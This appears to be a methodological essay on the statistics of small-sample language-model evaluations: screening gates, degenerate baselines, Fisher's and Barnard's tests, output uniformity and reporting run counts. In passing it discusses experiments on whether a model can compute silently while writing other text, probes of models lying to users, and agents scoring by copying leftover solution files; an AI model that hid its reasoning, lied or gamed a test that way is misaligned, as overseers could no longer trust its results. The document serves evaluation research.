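### One success in a thousand runs

A thread on the forum LessWrong shows screening and confirmation at much lower rates. The user eggsyntax asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, to multiply 382 by 4837. It got the answer wrong in all 8 runs when it had to reply with only a number, and right in 5 of 8 when it could reply as it liked. eggsyntax also tested whether it could work on the problem silently while writing something else, such as a limerick about elephants. It failed in all 12 runs, and eggsyntax concluded that it seemed unable to do this.

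Twelve failures can't support that. The exact upper bound for 0/12 is 22%, and a behaviour that occurs in 1% of runs would not appear in twelve runs 89% of the time. Another user, james oofou, ran the same prompts 1,000 times each with similar results, then wrote a new prompt that explained more clearly what he wanted and had the model write about elephants' trunks. The model gave the right answer in 10 of 1,000 runs, which puts the rate between about 0.5% and 1.8%. Two comparison prompts without the elephants scored 0/1,000 each. If all three prompts had the same success rate, the chance of all ten successes coming from the elephant prompt would be about 1 in 59,000.

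But the comparison prompts were only half as long, and eggsyntax suggested that the extra length alone might give the model more room to compute. So james oofou tried a longer prompt, again without the elephants, and the model was right once in 1,000 runs. He then ran that prompt 5,000 more times and got no further successes.

He wrote that the single success may have been a fluke, which is partly right. If the true rate had been 1 in 1,000, the rate in the first batch, there would have been only a 0.7% chance of 5,000 fresh runs all failing. He made those runs because the first batch had contained a success, so that batch was likely to overstate the rate. All 6,000 runs together give an estimate of 1 in 6,000, with an exact 95% interval from about 1 in 240,000 to 1 in 1,100. The model still produced the right number once, but it may have guessed the number rather than calculated it, since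 the last digit is easy to work out and rough arithmetic gives the first few.

The extra runs also strengthen the elephant result, because prompt length now looks like a poor explanation for 10 successes in 1,000. But the thread contains no second batch to confirm that result, and james oofou was nearly out of credit.

### What a strict gate throws away

A behaviour with a rate of 1% would pass a 3/3 screen one time in a million. The screen would have discarded the elephant prompt, along with anything else that a model does only occasionally. Naskręcki's *Performance Analysis of Repeated LLM Attempts at a Research-Level Mathematics Problem* covers eleven attempts at a very hard problem in arithmetic geometry, of which one was correct. At a rate of 1 in 11, three runs would have only a 25% chance of producing at least one success. Yet one correct solution to such a problem is worth having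 if someone can check it.

Medical statisticians have usually accepted this kind of loss. *Multistage designs for phase II clinical trials* explains that accepting a useless drug wastes money and exposes more patients to it. Rejecting a useful drug loses a treatment but saves money, and the paper notes that researchers often treat this as the lesser error. This preference rests on a view about which effects matter. Rubinstein writes in *Phase II design* that the traditional target was a response rate of 20%, because drugs below that level were thought unlikely to help patients live longer, though more recent drug development has challenged this approach.

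That premise doesn't hold for every behaviour of a language model. If the 100 probes test whether a model lies to its user, it lies 30% of the time on each of the 90 "unreliable" ones, and a 3/3 screen discards nearly all of them. They are false leads only for the claim that the model usually lies. For many safety questions, missing a behaviour is worse than wasting a few hundred runs, which reverses the medical argument.

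Lower gates require more runs, however. If the researcher admitted every probe with at least one success in three runs, she would send 69 of her 100 candidates to confirmation and need 784 runs, compared with 1,000 for running every candidate ten times. Gehan's gate, which requires at least one success in 14 runs, admits 96% of behaviours with a rate of 20% and 51% of those with a rate of 5%, but only 13% of those with a rate of 1%. To have a 95% chance of seeing a 1% behaviour on any given probe, she would need 299 runs per probe, or 29,900 for all 100. She would then have to check every success by hand, because a judge that wrongly passes one run in a hundred would produce about three false successes per probe.

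It is better to choose a screening threshold that suits the claim. A researcher looking for behaviours that people can depend on loses little by requiring 2/3 or 3/3 successes, since a behaviour that occurs 1% of the time is useless to her anyway. A researcher who wants to know whether a behaviour is possible should keep any candidate that succeeds at least once, test fewer candidates with more runs each, and try to raise the success rate before doing more runs, as james oofou did by rewriting the prompt. Weak results can also be early signs of something stronger. On a related question, Redwood Research's *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens* found that newer models that had to answer maths problems immediately could use extra text, such as the numbers from 1 to N, to process the problem. A team that had ruled out the ability after 0/12 successes would have had no reason to test for it again.

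## When the baseline gives the same answer every time

A probe can pass screening and confirmation even if the change the researcher is testing has no effect, because the model may behave the same way without that change. So she also runs her baseline, the original report in which every column adds up. Suppose the model flags an error in all three runs on the doctored report and in none of the three on the original.

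Her baseline is *degenerate*, meaning that all its runs give the same output or score, so its measured variation is zero. It may still be noisy, so a departure from it is not necessarily an effect. A result of 0/3 only rules out rates above 63%, and the three runs may agree for reasons that have little to do with the original report.

### Why the runs agree

The three runs in each condition may be copies of a single run, because software can return a stored answer, reuse a random seed or always pick the most probable token. The researcher's 3/3 against 0/3 would then be only 1/1 against 0/1. A model that flags an error half the time on either report would produce that result a quarter of the time.

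To check, she can compare the full texts instead of the scores, since long answers from fresh runs rarely match word for word, even at temperature 0. If her summaries match exactly, she can ask for a short story three times with the same set-up. If the stories are identical too, she has to turn off the cache, vary the seed or raise the temperature before she continues.

She can't rely on the temperature she requested, because some providers ignore it. Parikh (2026), in *The One-Word Census*, asked 105 models 96 questions such as "Name a tree", eight times each at a requested temperature of 1 and again at 0. For 58 models, the answers became more uniform at 0. For the other 47, including every Claude model and every GPT model from GPT-5 on, the spread stayed about the same. An unchanged spread doesn't prove that the setting was ignored, however. Claude Opus 4.5 gave only about 1.2 distinct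 answers per question in eight runs at the higher temperature, so its spread might not have shrunk measurably even if the setting had been applied.

A model can also make fresh draws and still repeat itself, because it puts nearly all its probability on one answer. In Parikh's census, DeepSeek v3-0324 gave eight identical answers to 35 of the 96 questions. It was evidently making fresh draws, since its answers to the other 61 varied. The later DeepSeek v3.2 gave eight identical answers to only 7 questions, so a researcher can't assume that a new release will be as uniform as the old one. A researcher can't tell from three identical answers whether the model gives that answer with a probability of 0.999 or 0.8, but can check by making more runs or, where the provider reports them, looking at the token probabilities.

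If the texts differ but the scores don't, the score may be at the bottom or top of its scale (a *floor* or *ceiling effect*). To check for a floor, the researcher can have the model summarise a report with a glaring error, such as a total ten times too large. If that also scores 0/3, either the model never mentions errors in summaries or the judge fails to recognise when it does. She can tell which by reading the transcripts. To check for a ceiling, she can use a report with no figures in it. If the judge still finds a flagged error, it is probably counting a stock warning as one.

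### What zero variation does to the statistics

The usual test for a difference between two averages, the t-test, divides the difference by its standard error:

$$t = \frac{\bar x_1 - \bar x_0}{\sqrt{s_1^2/n_1 + s_0^2/n_0}}$$

where x̄ is the average score in each condition, s is the standard deviation and n is the number of runs. With 3/3 against 0/3, both standard deviations are zero and t is 1/0. With 3/3 in both conditions, it is 0/0. Depending on the software, the researcher gets an error message, an infinite value or a p-value of zero. A p-value of zero would mean that chance could never produce her result, but if the model flags an error half the time on either report, chance produces it once in 64 experiments.

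Standardised effect sizes are also unreliable here. Glass's delta divides the difference by the baseline's standard deviation, which is zero, so any difference counts as infinite. Cohen's d pools the variation from both conditions, so it stays finite if the treated runs vary, but it can still mislead. Suppose a judge rates how clearly each summary warns of an error, from 0 to 10. The baseline runs score 0, 0 and 0, and the treated runs score 0, 0 and 1. Cohen's d is then 0.82, a large effect by the usual convention. It would also be 0.82 if the 1 were a 10, because the difference and the standard deviation grow in proportion.

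An informal reading of the outputs can go wrong in the same way. Suppose a model gives its usual response 90% of the time, whichever report it gets. Even when three baseline runs all give the usual response, at least one of three treated runs will deviate 27% of the time, so a researcher who counts any deviation as an effect will be wrong that often.

### Comparing 3/3 with 0/3

*Fisher's exact test*, named after the statistician Ronald Fisher, avoids standard deviations by counting arrangements. It takes the total number of successes as given, which here is three in six runs. If the planted error made no difference, any three of the six runs would be equally likely to be the successful ones. There are 20 ways to choose them, and only one puts all three on the doctored report:

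$$p = 1\Big/\binom{6}{3} = \frac{1}{20} = 0.05$$

That is the one-sided p-value. A two-sided test also counts the opposite result, 0/3 on the doctored report and 3/3 on the original, which doubles the p-value to 0.10.

George Barnard, who also proposed the stopping rule principle, introduced an alternative. Barnard (1945), in *A New Test for 2 × 2 Tables*, announced the test, and Barnard (1947) shows how the calculation works. The researcher assumes that both conditions share one success rate, adds up the probabilities of all results at least as extreme as hers, and takes the largest total over every possible value of that rate. No one-sided result is more extreme than 3/3 against 0/3, so there is only one probability to maximise:

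$$\max_p\; p^3(1-p)^3 = \left(\tfrac12\right)^6 = \frac{1}{64} \approx 0.016$$

The two-sided value is 2/64, or about 0.031.

The tests disagree because they compare the result with different sets of possible outcomes. With three runs in each condition and a success rate of 0.5, all 64 sequences of outcomes are equally likely, and 20 of them contain exactly three successes. Fisher's test compares the observed sequence with those 20, while Barnard's compares it with all 64. Only 3/3 against 0/3 gives a one-sided Fisher p-value as low as 0.05. The next strongest results, such as 2/3 against 0/3, give 0.20. If the two conditions have the same success rate, 3/3 against 0/3 occurs at most once in 64 experiments on average, so a researcher who uses Fisher's test at the 5% level will falsely claim a difference at most 1.6% of the time.

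Statisticians have argued about this for decades. *Conditional and Unconditional Tests (and Sample Size) Based on Multiple Comparisons* favours tests like Barnard's and reports that fixing the total number of successes can lose up to 26% of the information in the data. In *Elucidating the Foundations of Statistical Inference with 2 x 2 Tables*, Choi, Blume and Dupont (2015) argue that the loss is often negligible and that the larger problem is how few possible results a small experiment has. When they compare 1/10 with 5/10, common methods give p-values from 0.049 to 0.143. They recommend reporting a likelihood ratio instead.

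For 3/3 against 0/3, the likelihood ratio favours separate rates of 1 and 0 over a shared rate of 0.5 by 64 to 1. Fixing the total, as Fisher's test does, reduces this to 20 to 1, a loss that isn't negligible in an experiment this small. Both figures are high because they compare the shared rate with the pair of rates that fits the data best. If all values between 0 and 1 are equally likely for each rate, the data favour separate rates over a shared one by about 9 to 1.

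Barnard's test suits the researcher's design better, because she fixed the number of runs in each condition but not the total number of successes. She has to choose the test, and whether it is one-sided, before the runs. *Non-Lethal Blood Sampling of Fish in the lab and Field* gives a typical reason for a one-sided test: the researchers expected sampling to raise mortality from zero, not lower it. She could also plan from the start to make four runs in each condition. For 4/4 against 0/4, Fisher's two-sided p-value is 2/70, or 0.029, so both tests reject a shared rate at the 5% level and the choice between them matters much less.

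The separate intervals for the two rates overlap, but this doesn't show that the rates could be equal, so it doesn't contradict Barnard's result. The exact 95% interval is 0.292 to 1 for 3/3 and 0 to 0.708 for 0/3, so both contain 0.5. Each result alone is plausible at that rate, with a probability of 12.5%, but the probability of getting both is only 1.6%.

Even so, the result leaves the size of the difference very uncertain. If the flagging rate is p₁ with the planted error and p₀ without it, the probability of getting 3/3 and 0/3 is p₁³(1 − p₀)³. The smallest difference that keeps this probability at 5% or more is between p₁ = 0.607 and p₀ = 0.393. The researcher can therefore claim with one-sided 95% confidence that the planted error raises the flagging rate by at least 21 percentage points, although the observed difference is 100 points.

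### When both conditions score 3/3

If the model flags an error in all three runs on the original report as well as all three on the doctored one, the doctored report cannot have a higher rate of flags. Fisher's and Barnard's tests both give a p-value of 1, and the chi-squared test, a common approximation for larger samples, divides zero by zero. *Do Baseline P-Values Follow a Uniform Distribution in Randomised Trials?* mentions one such table in its simulation of two groups of ten.

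The change may have an effect even when both reports score 3/3, because those scores are compatible, at one-sided 95% confidence, with a flagging rate of 100% on one report and 37% on the other. A baseline of 3/3 is still useful for testing a change that should make the behaviour less common, such as an instruction to summarise without comment, because the rate can fall a long way.

When the baseline rate is already close to 1, detecting an increase takes many runs. If the true baseline rate is 0.95, it can rise by at most five percentage points. By the usual normal approximation, detecting a rise to 0.99 with 80% probability takes about 280 runs in each condition.

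### Naming the behaviour after seeing the outputs

So far the criterion has been fixed in advance. Suppose instead that the researcher reads three outputs, notices that they all do the same thing, and then calls it the behaviour. If a model gives answers A, B and C with probabilities 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, the chance that three runs agree is the sum of the chances for each answer:

$$0.7^3 + 0.2^3 + 0.1^3 = 0.343 + 0.008 + 0.001 = 0.352$$

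She will see a unanimous result 35% of the time, whichever answer she was looking for. If she had predicted C, the chance of getting it three times would have been one in a thousand, but she can't use that figure if she names C after seeing the results, because she would have named A or B just as readily if either had come up three times.

Free text has many more features that a reader could name. Suppose that 20 of them, such as a mention of the second quarter or a cautious closing sentence, each appear independently in half of a model's summaries. The chance that at least one appears in all three runs is 93%, since 1 − (7/8)²⁰ = 0.93.

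If she looks at the baseline's outputs before choosing the feature, she can still mistake chance for an effect. Even if the change does nothing, each of those 20 features has a 2/64 chance of appearing in all three runs of one condition and none of the other. The chance that at least one of the 20 separates the conditions this perfectly is 47%, so the p-value she would then quote, 0.05 or 0.016, would be far too low.

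Researchers often find behaviours worth testing through unplanned observations, so she shouldn't ignore them. Once she has noticed the feature, she should write down the criterion and then test it on fresh runs of both conditions. CITE likewise requires the experimenter to name the answer before sampling.

### How similar a model's outputs are anyway

Agreement between runs is weaker evidence the more a model tends to repeat itself, and language models often repeat themselves. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) gave models 100 open-ended requests, such as writing a motto or a metaphor, and collected 50 responses to each. They converted each response into an *embedding*, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and measured how similar the embeddings were on a scale where 1 is identical. The average similarity between one model's responses to the same request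 was above 0.8 in 79% of cases, even at a temperature of 1. The average similarity between different models' responses ranged from 0.71 to 0.82, and two Qwen models produced the same nine-word motto for a self-help page.

Those numbers also need a baseline. Jiang and colleagues mention that randomly paired responses score between 0.1 and 0.2, but most of those pairs answer different requests, and they describe the comparison as a reference for the scale, not a matched baseline. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) uses a closer baseline, pairs of responses that answer the same request with different ideas, such as calling time a river and calling it a thief. These pairs have a median similarity of about 0.7, and between 20% and 32% exceed 0.8. Jiang and colleagues' same-request pairs exceed 0.8 two to three times as often, so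 some convergence remains, but much of the apparent agreement comes from answering the same question.

Nobody has measured how similar people's answers to these requests would be. Schaeffer and colleagues ran a small pilot with paid participants but suspected that language models had written most of the answers. They also point out that identical answers are common when a prompt has an obvious reply, as when people complete the phrase "as busy as a".

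A unanimous result can be weak evidence, as the metaphor example shows. Among the responses that Jiang and colleagues shared, 90% compared time to a river. Three responses drawn at random from that pool would all make that comparison 73% of the time. A researcher who added a sentence about melancholy to the prompt and got three river comparisons would have no reason to think the sentence caused them. Time is an unusually uniform subject, among the least varied of the twelve that Schaeffer and colleagues tested.

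Parikh's census avoids embeddings by asking for one-word answers and counting exact matches. It now covers 105 models, up from 44 in an earlier version. When told to pick any word, the models chose "serendipity" 46% of the time. In 28 of the 96 categories, a single answer made up at least 80% of responses. "Oak" made up 95% of the trees that models named, compared with 31% of people's first answers in a published survey. In 18 of 20 categories, the models' most common answer had a larger share than people's most common answer. The comparison is rough, because the people were American students around 2004 who were listing as many examples as they could.

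For the same reason, agreement between different models is weak evidence. The forum post *What’s up with different LLMs generating near-identical answers?* reports that models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all told the same joke about atoms when asked for a funny joke. A researcher who confirms a finding on three models may therefore have much weaker evidence than three independent confirmations would provide.

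How uniform a model's answers are depends on its training and on how one defines agreement. *The Alignment Tax* (Liu, 2026) sampled ten answers to each of 790 questions from TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions. All ten answers had the same meaning for 40% of questions under one method of grouping answers, and for 79% under another. The instruction-tuned version of Qwen3-14B was unanimous on 28.5% of questions, compared with 1.0% for the version without that tuning. But a Mistral model was also unanimous on only 1.0%, so researchers have to measure uniformity for their own model and prompt.

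### What helps

Varying the prompt is worth trying first, since a baseline may be uniform only for one wording. The 105 models named diamond 30% of the time when Parikh asked for a gemstone, but the earlier 44 named it 88% of the time when he asked for "a precious stone". Asking a model to be original is less reliable. When Parikh asked the 44 models for an unusual fruit, the number of different answers rose from 4 to 12, but 44% of the answers were durian. Schaeffer and colleagues found that asking for startling or uncommon metaphors cut the most common idea's share from 48% to about 35% of the responses they could classify. The number of distinct ideas didn't rise significantly, and more responses could not be classified.

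Raising the temperature is a poor substitute. It changes what is being tested, many providers ignore the setting, and differently worded answers can mean the same thing. In *Multi-LLM Systems Exhibit Robust Semantic Collapse*, Kong, Lai and colleagues (2026) had copies of a model talk to one another for hundreds of rounds. When they raised the temperature from 0 to 2, the vocabulary of one small model, Phi-4, grew about 36-fold, while the difference in meaning between separate conversations fell from 0.45 to 0.02 on their scale. Long conversations between models may behave differently from single answers, but the result is a reason to check meanings as well as words.

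When the baseline succeeds every time, a harder probe usually helps more. Suppose a researcher is testing whether the instruction "check the totals" makes the model notice more errors, but it already notices a large error in 10/10 runs without the instruction. She can plant a smaller error. If the model then scores 4/10 without the instruction and 9/10 with it, Fisher's one-sided p-value is 0.029. Her claim is now about small errors, which may be more useful. A graded score can also reveal a difference, for example by recording whether the model identifies the incorrect figure, the column it is in, or only a general problem, but it doesn't help if every run gets the same grade.

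Token probabilities can immediately reveal a change that would take many runs to detect from the answers alone. If the model's probability of answering "yes" falls from 0.97 to 0.90, three runs in each condition will probably look the same, and an 80% chance of detecting the change would require about 190 runs in each. Parikh used token probabilities to study OLMo 3.1 32B, an open model, before and after a stage of training on example answers. At both stages, the model ranked the census's most common answer first among the leading candidates in 68% of categories. But that answer's average share of the candidates' probability rose from 0.44 to 0.58, which recording only the top choice would have missed. This method works best for short, fixed answers. A warning in a long summary can be worded in countless ways, so no single probability measures how likely the model is to give one.

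A second baseline tests whether any change to the prompt would have had the same effect. When a model's usual answer depends on the exact wording, almost any edit may change it. The researcher can change one figure in the report and adjust the total to match. If the model still flags an error, it is probably reacting to something other than the sum. She can also compare the baseline with itself. Parikh did this to check whether the models' answers had drifted between July and the autumn. The difference between the two sets of runs was 0.031 bits per category, and the difference between random halves of the same runs was 0.028, so the apparent drift was almost all noise.

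The simplest remedy is to run the baseline more times, which matters most when only some of the treated runs show the behaviour. The table shows how many baseline runs, all without the behaviour, the researcher needs to get a one-sided p-value of 0.05 or less from Fisher's exact test.

| Treated runs showing the behaviour | Baseline runs needed, all without it |
|---|---|
| 3/3 | 3 |
| 2/3 | 9 |
| 1/3 | 57 |

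With one deviation in three treated runs and none in n baseline runs, the p-value is 3/(n + 3), the chance that the single odd run falls among the treated ones. The researcher has to set the number of baseline runs in advance to avoid optional stopping. She can reuse a long baseline to test several changes to the same report, but the comparisons are then no longer independent. If a behaviour that occurs in 5% of runs happens not to appear in the baseline, every change she tests against that baseline will look slightly more effective than it is.

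## Reporting counts and sequences in place of percentages

"The model flagged the planted error 100% of the time" could describe three runs or 300. The one-sided 95% lower bound on the underlying rate is 0.368 after 3/3 and 0.990 after 300/300, and readers need the counts to calculate it. From 3/3, they can also see that one different outcome would have changed 100% to 67%.

*Basic Statistical Reporting for Articles Published in Biomedical Journals* (Lang and Altman, 2015) sets out the SAMPL guidelines, a general standard for medical writers. On percentages, *Summarizing Data*, a chapter from a manual on medical statistics, tells authors always to give the numerator and denominator, because a 20% success rate can mean 1 patient in 5 or 1,000 in 5,000. For samples below about 20, it suggests giving the actual numbers instead of percentages, though it calls the cut-off arbitrary. Its example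 of what to avoid, "33% of the rats lived, 33% died, and the third one got away", describes an experiment with only three rats.

The manual also warns about percentages of a subgroup, which readers can mistake for percentages of the whole sample. Suppose two of a researcher's five runs crash and the model flags the error in the other three. She could report success in 100% of completed runs or in 60% of all runs. If she writes "3 successes, 2 crashes", her readers can calculate both.

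### An eight-run log

A count can mislead too, if it leaves out some of the runs. Suppose the researcher's log looks like this:

success, failure; restart; success, success, failure; restart; success, success, success

If she reports only the last block, her result is 3/3. But six of her eight runs succeeded, so the full count is 6/8. If she had fixed the number of runs at eight in advance, the exact 95% interval for 6/8 would be 0.35 to 0.97, compared with 0.29 to 1 for 3/3. The lower limit is higher for 6/8 because it uses more data. By dropping the first two blocks, she hides the evidence that the model sometimes misses the error.

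Even the interval for 6/8 is only approximate, because she didn't fix the number of runs. She restarted the count after each failure and stopped after three successes in a row, so her log was bound to end with three successes. To allow for this, we can rank the possible results by how many runs the streak took. This gives a 95% interval of 0.17 to 0.91, because a model with a rate of 0.17 would complete the streak within eight runs only 2.5% of the time, and a model with a rate of 0.91 would need eight or more runs only 2.5% of the time. Other rankings would give somewhat different limits, and a Bayesian could use 6/8 as it stands. A reader who sees only "6/8" wouldn't know to choose between these methods.

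### What the order of the runs can show

The order of the results can also show that the runs weren't all repeats of the same experiment, perhaps because the provider changed the model behind its interface. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union, warns that providers can change a model's configuration and that such changes are hard to detect from aggregate results. If a model flags the error in every run on Monday and in none on Thursday, its overall rate of 50% doesn't describe either day.

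A similar pattern can appear if the researcher edits the judge's instructions halfway through. If she has kept the transcripts, she can fix this by rescoring all of them with the final instructions. A change of model is harder to fix because she usually can't repeat the earlier runs.

Runs can also affect one another. Suppose a coding agent saves its solution in a folder that the researcher forgets to clear. If later runs find the file and copy it, the log will show failures up to the first success and only successes after that. The guide lists leftover solution files among the ways a model can score well without solving the task.

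With only a few runs, however, the order is weak evidence of any of these problems. If the success rate is constant and the runs are independent, three successes and three failures can come in 20 equally likely orders. One of these is three successes followed by three failures, which looks like a sudden change in the model. The reverse order and the two perfectly alternating orders would look just as suspicious, so a researcher alert to all four patterns will see one of them in a fifth of experiments with three successes and three failures.

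The eight-run log is even less informative. Under her stopping rule, it must end with a failure and then three successes, and three successes in a row any earlier would have ended the experiment. Six successes and two failures can therefore come in only two orders, both with the failures in the first five runs, so their early timing doesn't show that the model improved.

Longer sequences can be much stronger evidence. Six successes followed by six failures is one of 924 possible orders of those results. If the researcher knows that the provider released an update after the sixth run, she can compare the runs before and after the update with Fisher's exact test. If she noticed the break only by looking at the results, she should treat it as a reason to check the model version, the judge's instructions and the agent's folder, then make fresh runs.

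### Why counts can be pooled

Counts from separate experiments can be added together if the settings and criterion are the same. If one team gets 3/3 on a probe and another gets 12/20, the combined result is 15/23, or 65%. If the teams reported only 100% and 60%, a third researcher couldn't weight the results by the number of runs. She might average them and get 80%, which gives three runs as much weight as twenty.

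Separate counts for each task are more useful still, because readers can also calculate pass@k and pass^k from them. Suppose one agent succeeds in 5/10 runs on each of two tasks, and another succeeds in 10/10 on one task and 0/10 on the other. Both average 50%, but the estimated chance that two attempts at the same task both succeed, averaged over the tasks, is 22% for the first agent and 50% for the second. Bjarnason and colleagues complain that papers too rarely state even how many runs an average is based on.

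### Six in ten against three in ten

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reported its results for "The Last Ones", a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network, as counts. AISI estimates that a person would need 20 hours to complete the attack. According to its *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026), Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed it in 6 of 10 attempts and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10.

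As percentages, 60% and 30% make one model look twice as reliable as the other. The exact 95% intervals, 0.26 to 0.88 for 6/10 and 0.07 to 0.65 for 3/10, overlap widely. Fisher's two-sided test gives a p-value of 0.37, so chance alone could easily produce a gap this large.

The result still favours Mythos Preview, which has a 90% chance of having the higher true rate if all rates were equally plausible for both models beforehand. AISI would have needed about 40 attempts per model to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between true rates of 0.6 and 0.3. Readers can do these calculations only because AISI published the counts.

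Pooling requires care here because AISI tested two checkpoints, or saved versions, of Mythos Preview. The earlier one completed this attack in 3 of 10 attempts and the newer one in 6 of 10. Someone who went by the model's name might combine these into 9/20, which would match neither checkpoint's success rate if the newer one really is better. AISI describes the newer checkpoint's cyber results as stronger, but comparing 6/10 with 3/10 again gives a p-value of 0.37. The newer checkpoint also completed a second simulation, "Cooling Tower", in 3 of 10 attempts, which is better evidence of improvement because no model had completed it before.

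An average can also hide differences between runs. The earlier checkpoint completed an average of 22 of the 32 steps. Three of its ten attempts completed all 32, so the other seven must have averaged about 18. A list of all ten step counts would show whether those seven stopped at the same obstacle or at different ones.

AISI is less careful with its separate set of shorter cyber tasks. It reports in a footnote that Mythos Preview completed all six of the longest ones "100% of the time", but doesn't give the number of attempts, so readers can't calculate a lower bound on the success rate for any of them.

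### What reporting standards require

Recent standards for AI evaluations ask for the number of runs, but some more strongly than others. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, propose 28 criteria for reports on whether models have dangerous chemical or biological capabilities. On one criterion, a report earns partial credit for giving a measure of uncertainty, but needs the number of runs for full credit. This gives too much credit to small unanimous results. An evaluator who gets 3/3 and uses the textbook formula can report "100% ± 0" and earn partial credit, although the error bar is meaningless. McCaslin and colleagues also want evaluators to state whether they decided before or after the test what a score would mean.

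In its guide, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science tells evaluators to run each test item several times and document how many times they ran it. It sets no minimum, but tells them to weigh the number of runs against their budget. It also tells them to keep the full logs, including the judge's, and to record the model version, the provider, and any settings they tried and discarded. The guide doesn't formally cover tests of how likely a model is to behave in a certain way, which include many probes, but this advice applies to them too.

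The guide also asks evaluators to label each log as a debugging run, a development run or a final run. Labels help only if the researcher assigns them before she sees the results. Otherwise she could, even in good faith, label the first two blocks of the eight-run log "debugging" and report 3/3.

*Evaluation Cards* (2026) proposes a format for evaluation reports that would make that harder. Evaluators would register a reporting plan in advance and keep complete logs, including failures and retries, in enough detail for an outsider to reconstruct what happened. They would therefore have to disclose both restarts.

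A confidence interval doesn't replace these details. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from Canada's innovation department (ISED), recommends intervals for almost all evaluations. In its example, a model answers 83 of 100 questions correctly, which gives an interval from 74% to 89% for its performance on similar questions. To learn how often the model would answer one particular question correctly, a reader would still need the count of correct answers from repeated runs of that question.

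### A filled-in template

The researcher could report her eight runs as follows.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Probe | A quarterly financial report with one figure changed so that a column no longer adds up, and a request for a one-page summary |
| Criterion, written before run 1 | Success: the summary points out that the column's total is wrong. Failure: anything else, including a general warning about the figures or a run that ends without a summary |
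| Settings | Model name and dated version; the developer's own interface; temperature 1; no tools; a new conversation for each run |
| Scoring | One person read every summary |
| Planned runs | 3 |
| Stopping rule | None written in advance. The researcher started again after each failure and stopped after three successes in a row |
| Every run, in order | 2 September: success, failure; restart; success, success, failure (timed out); restart. 3 September: success, success, success |
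| Exclusions | None |
| Candidates tried | Four planted errors, one run each. The model flagged two, and the researcher chose one of those. The result below leaves out these four runs |
| Baseline | No runs of the original report |
| Result | 6/8. The 95% interval is 0.35 to 0.97 for a fixed number of runs, or 0.17 to 0.91 if it allows for the stopping rule |

This account lets readers judge the experiment's flaws. The experiment had no baseline, so readers can't tell whether the planted error caused the warnings. They can also disagree with the researcher's choices. Someone who thinks a timeout doesn't show whether the model notices errors can drop run 5 and get 6/7. Mustahsan and colleagues instead counted timeouts as wrong answers, because such failures also happen when people use agents in practice.

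Readers can also apply a different analysis to the same sequence. Under the betting rule for a small team, the running number would be 1.36 after these eight runs, far below the 20 needed to make a claim, so the researcher would have done more runs.

### When percentages are easier to read

One objection to reporting sequences is that a table full of them is tedious to read, and rates are easier to compare. *Summarizing Data* also says that percentages are useful for comparing groups of different sizes. Few people can see at a glance whether 11/16 is better than 7/9, but 69% and 78% are easy to compare.

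Readers still need the counts to see how little that comparison means. If one of the seven successes had been a failure, the second result would have been 6/9, or 67%, and the order would have reversed. The researcher can give both the percentage and the count, as in "69% (11/16)". When every probe has the same number of runs, she doesn't need percentages, because 6/10 and 3/10 are as easy to compare as 60% and 30%.

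An evaluator with hundreds of probes can put the rates and counts in the main table and the sequences in a file. Sometimes she can't publish full transcripts, for example when they contain instructions for a cyberattack. McCaslin and colleagues suggest sharing sensitive details with an independent body, which can then confirm them publicly. A list of successes and failures seldom needs such protection, and for a probe with eight runs it fits on one line.
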